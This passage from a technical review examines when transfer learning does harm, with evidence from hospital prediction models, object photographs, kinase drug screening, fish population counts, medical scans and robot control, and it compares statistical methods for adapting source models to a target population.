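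How long it lasts depends on which parameters the researchers update and when they stop. CPRD, the research service that supplied the UK data, published a project summary describing a plan to train the Spanish models on UK patients "for a few more epochs", or passes through the data. That may be too few to undo what a network learned from over a million patients elsewhere. If the researchers also froze some layers, the result would resemble the one Pardo and colleagues got in Amsterdam, where freezing a time layer turned a small gain into a loss. Training every layer until the error on held-back UK patients stopped falling would show how much of the shortfall comes from the procedure.

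Transfer can help more when the target dataset is smaller. The heart-failure model of Rao and colleagues, which also predicts death, did benefit from transfer. It had 21,767 US patients to learn from, about a seventieth of the number in the UK cohort.

### Different codes for the same facts

Hospitals and countries also record the same facts under different codes. What a network learns about one code does not carry over to a different code for the same disease. This can make any outcome look hard to transfer, whether it depends on physiology or clinical practice.

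Two health systems can record very different data, even within one field of medicine. In *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability*, which covers models that detect infections acquired during health care, 45% of the data elements in the training records were absent from the second system's records. Grouping related codes into standard categories roughly halved the drop in AUROC between the two systems.

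GRASP, a network described in *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries*, does not need matching codes. A large language model converts each code into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so codes with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers trained GRASP on UK Biobank to predict death and the onset of 21 diseases, then applied it in Finland and at Mount Sinai in the United States. Its average gain in C-index was 83% larger in Finland and 35% larger at Mount Sinai than the gain from models without the language component. These percentages compare gains that may be small. For example, if the other models added 0.010 to the C-index in Finland, GRASP would have added about 0.018.

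All three datasets had been converted to a common format, so this evidently doesn't remove every difference in coding. However, the comparison is between two kinds of direct transfer, so it can't show whether GRASP would beat a model trained in Finland. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) also used language models to represent records in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*. In UK Biobank, one of their models predicted hospital admission, disease onset and death better than the Stanford foundation model from Zhang's comparison. Better handling of codes may therefore also help predict organisational outcomes such as hospital admission.

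Another approach is to keep using source records while adapting the network. *Domain Adaptation Strategies for Transformer-Based Disease Prediction Using Electronic Health Records* tested this on a network pretrained on more than 3.5 million US patients, with UK Biobank as the target. Across six conditions, with target datasets of 701 to 8,905 patients, the adaptation methods beat ordinary fine-tuning, especially when there was little target data. In *Can Machine Learning Models Trained on U.S. Health Data Predict Diseases*, an account of the same research, Driever writes that results improved more for larger datasets, such as the one for chronic lung disease, than for smaller ones, such as the one for Parkinson's disease. Both statements could be true if the first compares amounts of data for a given disease and the second compares different diseases. All the outcomes were diseases, so the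 study can't show whether organisational outcomes would have gained less, and it doesn't separate differences in coding from other differences between the countries.

In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of coding. They used seven databases from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria, with records in English, Dutch and German. They trained a separate model for each database and one pooled model for all seven, then repeated this with different ways of representing the records. The outcomes included death, length of stay, kidney injury and future laboratory results. The table gives the average AUROC over all outcomes and databases.

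| How the model represents the records | Separate models | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| 48 variables matched by hand | 0.780 | 0.774 |
| Each hospital's own codes | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Text descriptions | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| Text descriptions translated into English | 0.767 | 0.785 |
| Translated text, with a network that searches the patient's history | 0.776 | 0.788 |

Pooling lowered the average AUROC at each of the seven databases when the model used codes or hand-matched variables, and raised it at each when the model used translated text. The patients and outcomes were the same throughout, and the second, third and fourth rows use networks with essentially the same structure, so changing how the records were represented was enough to turn negative transfer into positive transfer. Switching from codes to text helped even without translation, and it accounts for more of the improvement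 than translation does.

Pooling helps less when a hospital already has a good local model. The best separate models averaged 0.780 and the best pooled model 0.788. Pooling still did harm when variables were matched by hand, which removed the problem of unfamiliar codes, so differences in coding can't be the only cause. Text may also contain clues about which database a record came from, which would let one network learn different patterns for different hospitals. Hur and colleagues average their results over all the outcomes, so it remains unknown whether predictions of death gained more from pooling than predictions of length of stay.

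## Does negative transfer follow the same pattern outside patient records?

Researchers who study hospitals have to work with existing populations, so they can rarely control how much a source differs from a target. Researchers in other fields sometimes can, and one team has also varied how many sources a model learns from. The table shows which of three factors researchers changed in each of five applications.

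| Application | Difference between source and target | Amount of target data | Breadth of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predicting drug activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counting fish | Yes | No | No |
| Reading medical scans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correcting robots | No | No | Yes |

### Photographs with deliberate errors

Wang and colleagues tried out their definition of negative transfer on photographs of 31 kinds of object. The target pictures came from a digital SLR camera and the source pictures from Amazon's website. They distorted each source picture with a fixed probability, for example by rotating it or adding speckles. Independently, and with the same probability, they replaced its label with a random one. They also varied the share of the target's training pictures that had labels. Their network trained on both sets at once and learned features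 that don't reveal which set a picture came from. The local-only baseline was the same network without the source pictures. These are the transfer gains, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Target pictures with labels | No corruption | 30% corrupted | 70% corrupted | 90% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +73.7 | +37.3 | +17.2 | +9.7 |
| 10% | +28.4 | +4.4 | −1.2 | −18.4 |
| 30% | +1.5 | −6.5 | −8.9 | −28.4 |
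| 50% | −4.6 | −12.1 | −18.8 | −23.2 |

The gain shrinks from left to right in every row, and from top to bottom in every column except at the bottom of the last one. With no labels, the local-only network performed at chance, so even a badly corrupted source helped. Even the intact source did harm when half the target pictures were labelled. The point at which transfer began to do harm depended on the source. Webcam pictures look much more like the target pictures, and an intact webcam source still added 11.7 points with half the target pictures labelled.

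Wrong labels seem to have caused most of the harm. When Wang and colleagues distorted every webcam picture but left the labels alone, transfer still raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points with 30% of the target labelled. When they corrupted both pictures and labels at a rate of 70%, transfer lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. This fits the theory that covariate shift is less dangerous than conditional shift. But random labels are an unusual kind of conditional shift, because they add noise without favouring any particular wrong answer. Even at a corruption rate of 90%, a picture's correct label is the most likely one, at 13% against 3% for each of the others. Transfer from a hospital whose records consistently favour a wrong answer could do more harm.

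The effect of transfer also depended on the algorithm. With 70% corruption and few target labels, six neural-network methods ranged from an average gain of 2.7 points to an average loss of 4.4 points across eight pairs of image collections.

### Compounds that block a protein

In drug design, the target can be a protein for which chemists have tested few compounds. Mera, Vogt and Bajorath (2025), in *A meta-learning framework to mitigate negative transfer in transfer learning*, studied kinases, a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs block. They had measurements for 7,098 compounds and 162 kinases, and used 19 kinases in turn as the target. For each target, they pretrained a neural network on the other kinases' data, fine-tuned it on 50 compounds tested against the target, and used it to rank the remaining compounds by their chance of being active. They repeated the fine-tuning 50 times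 with different sets of 50 compounds.

Mera and colleagues measured harm with a negative transfer index, which is the transfer gain in average AUROC with its sign reversed. They took the formula from Wang and colleagues but, unlike them, compared two different kinds of model, a random forest trained only on the target and a fine-tuned neural network. They also trained neural networks on the target alone, and these did worse than the forests. Some of the harm they report may therefore come from using a neural network with 50 examples rather than from the other kinases' data.

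Kinases are similar enough for one compound to block several of them. When such compounds appeared in both source and target, the models' median AUROCs ranged from about 0.75 to 0.90. After Mera and colleagues removed the shared compounds from the source, the range fell to about 0.65 to 0.80. This drop has at least three possible causes. The removal made source and target less alike. It also cut the source from about 54,000 measurements to between 11,296 and 42,859. Finally, the researchers had to change the fine-tuning, because freezing the early layers now strongly reduced accuracy.

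When the source and target shared no compounds, standard transfer performed much better than the random forest for some kinases and worse for others. Mera and colleagues added a second network that gave each source compound a weight between 0 and 1, according to how much that compound helped predict the target's 50 compounds. This method, a form of meta-learning, ranked compounds significantly better than standard transfer for 12 of the 19 kinases and worse for one. It performed better than the random forest for 14 kinases and worse for two. For the kinases with the most negative transfer, it cut the loss in performance by about half, but the random forest remained the best model. When the source and target shared compounds, the weights improved the median AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.04.

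The amount of target data mattered much as it does in hospitals. With 25 compounds, all the models did worse, but their relative performance was similar. With 100 compounds, standard transfer had only a marginal effect. Local regression caught up at a similar amount of data in the kidney-function study, between 50 and 100 records.

### Fish that are harder to catch in high water

Wildlife agencies often track a fish population by the number caught per hour. But the catch also depends on the chance of catching each fish, which high water can reduce, so a low catch doesn't always mean there are few fish. Capture-recapture surveys, which mark fish, release them and count how many are caught again, can estimate both the number of fish and the chance of capture, but they cost too much to run everywhere. In *Accounting for variable detection functions in temporal abundance modeling via transfer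 learning*, Collins, Schliep and colleagues (2026) used one such survey to estimate how conditions affect the chance of capture, then applied the result to ordinary catch counts elsewhere.

The test used simulated populations over 17 years. The estimated effect of one condition in the capture-recapture survey was about −2 on the log-odds scale, and the true effect in the target was −1, −2 or −3. The comparison model assumed a constant chance of capture. The table gives each model's error in estimating the number of fish, and how often its 95% interval for the trend over time contained the true trend.

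| True effect in the target | Error, constant chance | Error, borrowed effect | Trend covered, constant chance | Trend covered, borrowed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 651 | 591 | 49% | 43% |
| −2 | 1,015 | 222 | 21% | 90% |
| −3 | 1,597 | 634 | 7% | 35% |

Borrowing reduced the error in all three cases, including the two where the effect had the right sign but the wrong size. It did not help detect the trend when the true effect was weaker than the borrowed one, since coverage fell from 49% to 43%. That six-point drop could be due to chance if this case, like the main ones, rests on 100 simulations. Borrowing also did not improve accuracy for a second group of fish whose chance of capture did not depend on conditions (the error was 149 with borrowing and 148 without).

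Collins and colleagues conclude that borrowing an effect may help as long as it has the right sign. That condition is probably too loose. Assuming a constant chance of capture means assuming an effect of zero. When the true effect was −1, a borrowed effect of −2 and an assumed effect of zero were equally far off, and borrowing reduced the error by only 9%. When the true effect was −3, the borrowed effect was off by one and zero was off by three, and borrowing reduced the error by 60%. By this reasoning, borrowing should start to do harm once the true effect is less than half the size of the borrowed one, but the simulations did not test effects that small.

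Real fish can differ by that much. In Pennsylvania's Juniata River, Collins and colleagues estimated the effect of streamflow at −1.92 for smallmouth bass under 200 mm and −0.87 for larger ones. Using the small fish's effect for the large fish would miss the estimate by 1.05, more than the 0.87 error from ignoring streamflow. This kind of difference is why they estimated the two sizes separately. They then transferred the effects to 19 sections of six rivers, and the estimated decline in one section became less severe. Nobody knows the true numbers there, so we can't tell whether borrowing helped. The two kinds of survey also differed in method, with crews doing the capture-recapture work by day and the ordinary counts at night.

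More counts would not correct a wrong borrowed effect, because the counts contain no information about the chance of capture. By contrast, a hospital that fine-tunes a risk model on its own patients can gradually override what the model learned from the source population.

### Everyday photographs and medical scans

Networks that read medical scans usually start from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of about a million everyday photographs. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested how much this pretraining helps. With around 200,000 photographs of the retina, it raised the AUROC of ResNet-50, a large standard network, from 0.964 to 0.967 for detecting diabetic eye disease. It made almost no difference to smaller networks. On chest X-rays, the pretrained ResNet-50 scored slightly higher for two of five findings and slightly lower for three, and most of these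 differences were within the variation between runs.

With only 5,000 retina photographs, pretraining raised the large network's AUROC from 0.922 to 0.946. A smaller network scored 0.936 without pretraining and 0.939 with it. More than half of the large network's gain therefore compensated for the network being too large for the data, and a hospital could have achieved that part by choosing a smaller network.

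Later results vary more. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained and untrained networks on four retinal tasks and found average gains in accuracy of 5 to 18 percentage points. The gains did not depend consistently on the amount of data. The largest was for grading diabetic eye disease, which had the most images (143,669), while the task with the fewest (2,264) gained 10.7 points. Gains also varied greatly by type of network. On the smallest dataset, pretraining raised one network's accuracy from 79.0% to 99.2% and another's by only 4.2 points. A much larger model pretrained on retinal images was the best only at grading diabetic eye disease, the hardest task.

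*From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, 2026) varied how closely the source resembled the target. The target task was to recognise 14 findings on chest X-rays from one US institution, with 75,312 training images. All the networks were small transformers of the same design, and Krones fine-tuned each one five times. All the extra pretraining in the table used unlabelled images.

| Pretraining | AUROC |
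|---|---|
| None | 0.648 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.778 |
| Photographs, then chest CT scans | 0.761 |
| Photographs, then retinal scans | 0.773 |
| Photographs, then X-rays from another hospital | 0.804 |
| Photographs, then the target's own X-rays | 0.811 |

Of the image types added, only X-rays improved on using photographs alone. Adding chest CT scans lowered the AUROC by about 0.017, but it stayed far above the untrained network's. Retinal scans did less harm than the chest CT scans, even though the CT scans showed the same part of the body as the target images. A doctor's sense of which images are related may therefore be a poor guide to which ones will help a network.

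The network without pretraining is a weak baseline here. Krones stopped fine-tuning after 30 passes through the data, while some earlier studies continued for 200, and an older type of network scored 0.751 without pretraining. A network pretrained only on the target's own X-rays scored 0.802. If pretraining counts as part of the algorithm, this network is the local-only model. Compared with it, pretraining on photographs alone did harm, and pretraining on photographs and then local X-rays gained only 0.009. Krones drew 100,000 pretraining images from a collection of about 112,000, so pretraining must have included more than half of the test images, though not their labels. This may have raised both scores that involve the target's own X-rays.

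Results are mixed on whether a medical source beats a general one. In *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models* (2025), a model pretrained on fetal ultrasound consistently outperformed larger models trained on everyday photographs. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025), a model trained only on everyday images beat some medical models on several tasks. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) found that networks for generating brain scans did best when they were trained on everyday images and then directly on the target scans. Their error score was 40.2, compared with 50.9 when training on simpler brain scans was added between the two steps and 75.4 when training on other radiology images was added instead. These three papers compare sources with each other, so they don't show whether any source did harm. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical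 Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) included networks without pretraining in its tests on 14 datasets, and warns against assuming that pretraining will improve every task.

### Robots that learn from two tasks or a hundred

Only the robotics study systematically varied the breadth of the source, and its new setting is a task rather than a population. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with a network that controls a simulated robot arm and had already been trained on all 130 tasks in a standard collection. They left this base network unchanged and trained a second, smaller network, the editor, to correct the arm's movements. They trained the editor by trial and error on 2, 16 or 112 of the tasks, then tested it, without further training, on 18 tasks not used to train it. The base network alone succeeded in about 23%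 of attempts.

The editor was trained in three ways. In the first, it replaced the base network's movements but was penalized for departing from them. In the second, it added a correction and was penalized similarly. In the third, it added a correction with a fixed maximum size and no penalty. The table gives success rates on the 18 unseen tasks.

| Tasks the editor learned from | Replacement with penalty | Correction with penalty | Correction with maximum size |
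|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4% | 19.7% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 40.3% | 45.1% | 23.1% |
| 112 | 57.6% | 53.7% | 50.0% |

The two-task editors succeeded in 87% to 94% of attempts at their own two tasks, so their results on the source tasks didn't show that transfer would do harm. With replacement, the two-task editor failed in 94% of the attempts that the base network would have succeeded in, compared with 27% for the 112-task editor. Training time doesn't explain the difference, because the 112-task editors already succeeded in 44% to 53% of attempts after about 51,000 updates, a fifth of the number the two-task editors received.

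Training on more source tasks probably helps partly by reducing the difference between source and target. As the number of source tasks grew, the average visual distance between scenes in the unseen tasks and the nearest source scene fell by half. Editors also turned more failures into successes in rooms where they had been trained on another task.

Most of the harm occurred on tasks that the base network could already do. On nine tasks that it almost never completed, the 112-task editors raised success by 31 to 42 points and spoiled very few attempts. On five tasks that it completed at least half the time, the editors with a penalty still raised success by 15 to 18 points, but the editor with a maximum size lowered it by two points. Similarly, transfer tends to help a hospital less as the hospital's own model improves. Halving every correction raised the success of all three 112-task editors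 and reduced the harm, much as giving the source less weight can work better than full pooling.

Huang and colleagues compared the base network with and without each editor. They didn't train an editor on each unseen task, so the losses are failures of direct transfer, not negative transfer as Wang and colleagues define it. The baseline was also weak because they made the base network choose new movements after every five steps instead of the eight it was designed for. When run as designed, it succeeded in 41% of attempts, about the same as the 16-task editors with a penalty.

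A narrow source also did harm with another robot and another simulator. An editor trained on four tasks raised success on those tasks from 75% to 84%, but lowered it on 12 others from 71% to 25%. Huang and colleagues didn't train a broader editor in this second setting, so the evidence that a broader source helps comes from one collection of simulated tasks.

### Which patterns recur

More target data reduced the benefit of transfer for kinases, retina photographs and photographs of objects, as it does for hospitals. Whether the benefit then turned into harm depended more on the method than on the field. Wang and colleagues kept training their network on the source pictures alongside the target ones, so the source pictures continued to influence it, and transfer became clearly harmful. Mera and colleagues used fine-tuning, and with 100 compounds the effect of transfer was close to zero. The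 formulas for pooling and fine-tuning predict this difference. The fish counts don't follow the pattern because they hold no information about the borrowed quantity.

A larger difference between source and target also tended to make transfer less useful, but each field needs its own measure of difference. For the photographs, errors in the labels mattered more than distortions of the image. For the fish, the usefulness of transfer depended on whether the borrowed effect was closer than zero to the true effect. For chest X-rays, the type of image mattered more than the part of the body.

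The benefit of training on broad sources is less certain outside robotics. Training on many hospitals made measurement patterns more useful at new hospitals, but adding a second hospital's X-rays often lowered a network's worst-group accuracy. When Mera and colleagues pretrained on 161 kinases, performance fell for some targets, and pooling petrol data from 17 other countries made predictions worse for most of the 18 countries tested. In both cases, the model had to make the same prediction from the same inputs, even though outcomes could differ between populations. The robot's editor receives input that shows which scene it is in, so it can learn a different correction for each. A hospital model can do the same only if its records contain whatever makes the hospitals differ.

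## Which methods limit the damage from a poorly matched source?

A hospital that doubts how well a source model fits its patients can choose how many of the model's parameters to re-estimate from its own data. If it re-estimates only one or two, chance has little effect on the result, but most of the source's errors remain. Re-estimating every parameter removes those errors, but also most of the benefit of using the source.

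### The steps of model updating

Clinical researchers update an existing model in steps. They estimate a new intercept, then a new slope as well, then new weights for selected predictors, and finally new weights for all of them. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* (2023) applied three kinds of update to a model that predicts whether a couple will have a baby after one or more cycles of IVF. These are some of the weights, on the log-odds scale:

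| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second cycle of treatment | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| Each year of infertility | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.016 |
| Sperm injected into the egg (ICSI) | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male-factor infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

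The new intercept is almost the same as the old one, so the model's average prediction was already about right. The original predictions were too spread out, so the new slope of about 0.75 cuts every weight by about a quarter. Only the revision shows that ICSI had stopped predicting success and that the weight for male-factor infertility had changed sign.

The number of events needed depends on the step. When an outcome is rare, the standard error of a new intercept is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events, so 100 events let a hospital estimate its overall risk level to within about 20%. The slope has a similar standard error if the linear predictor has a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. With 100 events, the hospital could barely distinguish a slope of 0.75 from 1. Estimating the weight of a single predictor takes far more data. If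 10% of the patients with the outcome have a certain condition, estimating its weight as precisely as the intercept takes about 1,100 events.

A common rule of thumb for a full refit is ten events per candidate predictor, which *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* (2017) used in its plans. *Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss* (2023) used a newer calculation, which aims to keep overfitting from exaggerating the weights by more than about 10%. For 19 candidate predictors, it gave 293 events among 1,810 patients, where the rule of thumb would require 190 events.

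Larger updates often aren't worth the extra data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) updated a model repeatedly over time. Refitting never performed better than recalibration and often needed much more data to do as well. The same was true of closed testing, which compares the possible updates and chooses the smallest one that fits the new data adequately. In the case study in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (2017), closed testing selected a full refit even though the updated models differed little in discrimination and calibration. But recalibration isn't enough when predictors have different effects in the two populations. Researchers may then have to re-estimate individual weights, according to the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated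 using clustered data* (2023).

None of these steps guarantees protection from negative transfer. Recalibration limits error due to chance but not error from wrong weights. A full refit to local data keeps only the source's list of predictors, so the result is a local-only model that gains nothing else from transfer.

### Correcting a few weights out of hundreds

When a model has hundreds of predictors, a small hospital can't re-estimate every weight, and its doctors may not know which ones are wrong. Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, developed a correction for models in which few of the weights differ between populations. It has two steps:

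1. Fit one set of common coefficients to the source and target records together, using a lasso penalty.
2. Hold these fixed and use the target records alone to estimate a correction to each coefficient, with a lasso penalty on the corrections. The final coefficients are the common ones plus the corrections.

As in Fu and Yang's corrected model for deaths in hospital, the second penalty sets most corrections to zero.

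Let h be the sum of the absolute differences between the source and target coefficients. With p predictors, of which s matter in the target, n target records and N source records, the squared error is of the order

s log p/(n + N) + the smallest of s log p/n, h√(log p/n) and h²

A lasso fitted to the target alone has error of order s log p/n. Suppose ten of 500 predictors matter, and there are 200 target records and 10,000 source records. Ignoring constants, this error is 0.31, and the correction reduces it to 0.09 if h is 0.5. With 2,000 target records, both errors are about 0.03, so the source no longer helps. The formula holds with high probability, not just on average. It assumes normally distributed predictors with the same correlations in every population, noise without extreme values, and a sufficiently small h. Li and colleagues relax the equal-correlation assumption later in the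 paper.

### Screening the sources

With many sources, the hospital also has to decide which to use. Li and colleagues' method, Trans-Lasso, splits the target records in half. On one half, it ranks the sources by how closely the associations between predictors and outcome match those in the target. It then fits a model with no source, one with the best source, one with the best two, and so on. It uses the other half to set each model's weight in the final average.

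Because one of the models uses no source, very bad sources can do only limited harm. With probability at least 1 − t, the squared prediction error on the second half is at most that of the best single model plus

4 × noise variance × log(number of sources/t)/n

With 26 sources, 200 target records, a noise variance of 1 and a t of 0.05, this allowance is 0.125. Li and colleagues call it almost negligible, but it is 40% of the local-only error of 0.31 in the example above. The model without sources also uses only half the target records, so the guarantee is relative to a weaker local model than the hospital could have built. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the bad sources, but it still allows some negative transfer.

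Tian and Feng (2021), in *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, extended the two-step correction to logistic regression and other models, and used cross-validation to screen sources. Their software divides the target records into parts. For each source, it leaves out one part at a time and fits models with and without that source. It rejects the source if including it makes predictions for the left-out parts clearly worse. Tian and Feng proved that, under their assumptions, the probability that the screening identifies the useful sources approaches 1 as the data grow. This result gives little assurance to a hospital with 20 events, because each part contains only a few of them.

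Their method needs the source's records, which privacy rules may make unavailable. The method in *Penalised regression with multiple sources of prior effects* (Rauschenberger, Landoulsi and colleagues, 2022) needs only the source's coefficients. It rescales them to fit the target data while keeping their signs and order, and discards a source if its rescaled coefficients don't predict significantly better than an intercept alone. It then combines the remaining sources' predictions with those of a local-only model, using weights chosen by cross-validation. This improved predictions in the paper's simulations and in an application. Keeping the order is a strong restriction, because the rescaling then can't correct the coefficient of a single predictor that matters much less locally.

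### Estimating dementia in Black and Hispanic Americans

Kim, Glymour and colleagues (2025), in *Improving accuracy in the estimation of probable dementia*, used the two-step correction for groups with few diagnosed cases. The target data came from 2,388 people aged 70 or over who had an hour of detailed cognitive testing. The source data came from 6,630 people in the larger US survey from which the target sample was drawn. These people had taken only brief tests, and an older algorithm, the Hurd model, had estimated their chance of dementia. Kim and colleagues fitted the first step to the source data alone, then corrected the result separately for each group. In the cross-validated check, they found no sign that the source would do harm.

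The table covers people who answered for themselves. The local model re-estimates the Hurd model on the target data.

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with dementia in the target | 23 | 18 | 155 |
| Brier score, Hurd model unchanged | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| Brier score, local model | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Brier score, two-step correction | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| AUROC, local model | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
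| AUROC, two-step correction | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The gain was clearest for Black participants and almost absent for white participants, who had many more cases. For Hispanic participants, the difference in Brier score was well within the variation between runs. The correction also improved calibration. For Black participants, the calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.29 with the local model and 0.70 after transfer. For Hispanic participants, it was 0.08 with the local model and 0.87 after transfer.

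Slopes that low are a sign of severe overfitting. The local model appears to have had no penalty, so a local lasso might have achieved part of the improvement without any source. Kim and colleagues also trained each model on people drawn at random, with replacement, from the target sample and tested it on the whole sample, so about 63% of the people tested were also in the training data. This overlap makes the results optimistic and favours both retrained models over the unchanged one.

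The study is also an easy test of transfer, because source and target came from the same survey and differed mainly in how they measured dementia. The source outcomes were the Hurd model's predictions, not new diagnoses. That model used much the same predictors, so the first step largely reconstructed it. The useful information ultimately came from an earlier study that clinically assessed 856 people.

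### When many weights differ slightly

The two-step correction fails when the populations differ slightly in many coefficients. Suppose the source is large enough to determine the common coefficients, and the 500 predictors are uncorrelated. The total squared difference is about 0.2 whether one coefficient differs by 0.45 or all 500 differ by 0.02. With 2,000 target records, the penalty in the second step is about 0.056, again ignoring constants. The correction removes nearly all of the single large difference, leaving a squared error of about 0.003. But differences of 0.02 are below the penalty, so the second step corrects none of them and the whole error of 0.2 remains. This is over six times the squared error of a local-only lasso, which would be about 0.03. The theorem offers no protection in this case because h is now 10.

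If two hospitals differ in an unrecorded cause of the outcome, the weight of every predictor associated with that cause can change. In the IVF model, the new slope changed every weight by a quarter. A two-step lasso correction would have to estimate each of those changes separately, whereas recalibration estimates only one number. Recalibration suits a source whose weights are all too large or too small by the same proportion, while the lasso correction suits a source with only a few wrong weights. For linear regression with at least five coefficients, Chen and colleagues' weighted average beats local least squares on average under either kind of difference.

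### Matching types of patient instead of hospitals

Screening whole hospitals can also discard useful data. Suppose that at every hospital, a risk factor adds ten days to recovery in children with a chronic condition and none in healthy children. If 80% of the source's patients and 20% of the target's have a chronic condition, the factor adds eight days on average at the source and two at the target. The source looks unsuitable, although the factor has the same effect on each type of child at both hospitals.

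*Targeted learning via probabilistic subpopulation matching* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation, motivated by predicting long COVID in children. For patients from all the hospitals, the method first uses data on each child's earlier health to estimate the probability that the child belongs to each of several types. The types are the same at every hospital, but their proportions vary. The method then transfers information within each type. In simulations, it predicted more accurately than both local-only models and methods that select whole sources.

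Liu and colleagues proved that if the error in identifying the types is small enough, the bound on the coefficients' error is the same as Tian and Feng's bound when every source is useful. This protects the hospital only if the number of types is known, patients of the same type have nearly the same coefficients at every hospital, and the risk factors in the prediction model contain no information about a patient's type. The last assumption would fail if, for example, age were one of the risk factors and older children were more likely to have a chronic condition. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will do at least as well as a local-only model.

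### Averaging over which sources to use

The two-step correction estimates the common coefficients and then treats them as fixed, although they may be uncertain when the sources are small. Wycoff, Arab and Singh (2026), in *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior*, instead estimate the source and target coefficients together. They give the target coefficients a Bayesian prior, which is a distribution that describes what values are plausible before one sees the data. This prior is centred on the single set of coefficients that would have the lowest total expected error across the sources.

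Fitting one model to the combined sources can give very different coefficients from averaging the sources' separate coefficients. Suppose an outcome falls as a predictor rises within each of two sources, but the source with higher values of the predictor also has much higher outcomes. The average slope is negative, while a line fitted through both sources slopes upwards. If the target population includes patients from both ranges of the predictor, the upward slope is the better starting point.

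Each source also has a switch that includes or excludes it, and the final prediction averages over the settings according to their probability. If there is exactly one combination of sources that reproduces the target's coefficients, the probability of that combination approaches 1 as all the datasets grow. When no combination is exact, the method favours those that come closest. For a single source and large datasets, the odds in favour of including it are roughly

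(size of the target's coefficients / size of the difference)^(number of predictors + 1)

where size is the sum of absolute values. With nine predictors and a difference half as large as the target's coefficients, the odds are 1,024 to 1. The switch therefore tests whether the source is a better guess than zero. That is easier than improving on a good local model, although the method also estimates how closely the target should follow the source.

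Wycoff and colleagues tested their method on gene activity in 37 human tissues. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of 399 others in a randomly chosen tissue, using 4, 8, 16 or 32 other tissues as sources. Over 100 repetitions, their method had the lowest median error, and its advantage was greatest with few sources. With few sources, Trans-Lasso had an only somewhat lower median error than simple pooling, and a higher error in unfavourable cases. But their method is slow, taking about five hours with 36 sources on an older graphics processor, and so far it covers only linear regression.

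The method's strongest guarantee is that, for a single average with known noise variances and no penalty on the source, its most probable estimate has a lower expected squared error than the two-step correction, whatever the true averages are. It isn't guaranteed to beat local data alone, because no method can do that for every possible difference between the two populations. In regression, a counterexample with two predictors shows that it doesn't always beat the two-step correction either.

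### Sharing risk patterns between diseases

Risk factors such as obesity and high blood pressure contribute to several diseases, so data on one disease can help estimate the risk of another. *Structured Transfer Learning for Survival Risk Stratification in Data-Sparse Clinical Cohorts* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CORE-Cox that uses this. It fits Cox regressions for several outcomes together in the source, on the assumption that a few shared patterns can describe all the weights. With 20 predictors and nine outcomes, two patterns would describe the 180 weights using only 58 numbers. CORE-Cox then holds the source weights fixed and uses the target data to estimate a penalised correction.

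The researchers tested it on nine outcomes in each of two datasets, with white people as the source and Asian people as the target.

| | UK Biobank | Boston intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Source patients | 150,093 | 15,997 |
| Target patients | 2,534 | 672 |
| Average C-index, local Cox regression | 0.733 | 0.628 |
| Average C-index, CORE-Cox | 0.766 | 0.658 |

In UK Biobank, CORE-Cox had a higher average C-index for every outcome than penalised local models, pooling, direct transfer and a version that corrected one outcome at a time. In Boston, CORE-Cox beat ordinary local Cox regression for eight outcomes but not for stroke. Yu and colleagues suggest that there were too few strokes to adapt the model, or that strokes in intensive care have different causes. The Boston outcomes were diagnoses recorded during the same hospital stay, so some patients probably had the disease before the prediction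 was made.

Pooling or direct transfer did worse than local training for some outcomes, including type 2 diabetes in UK Biobank and kidney disease caused by high blood pressure in Boston. CORE-Cox's gains in identifying high-risk patients were largest in these cases, which suggests that the correction prevented negative transfer. But the evidence for this protection is purely empirical, since the researchers have no theory of how the method behaves even in large samples. They also evaluated only how it ranks patients, not whether its predicted risks are accurate.

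### Training the source model for transfer

All these methods adapt a source model that is already trained. Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, studied how to train the source model itself. He considered ridge regression in both populations, with the target coefficients pulled towards the source's, and proved that the penalty that makes the source model most accurate is almost never the one that makes it most useful for the target.

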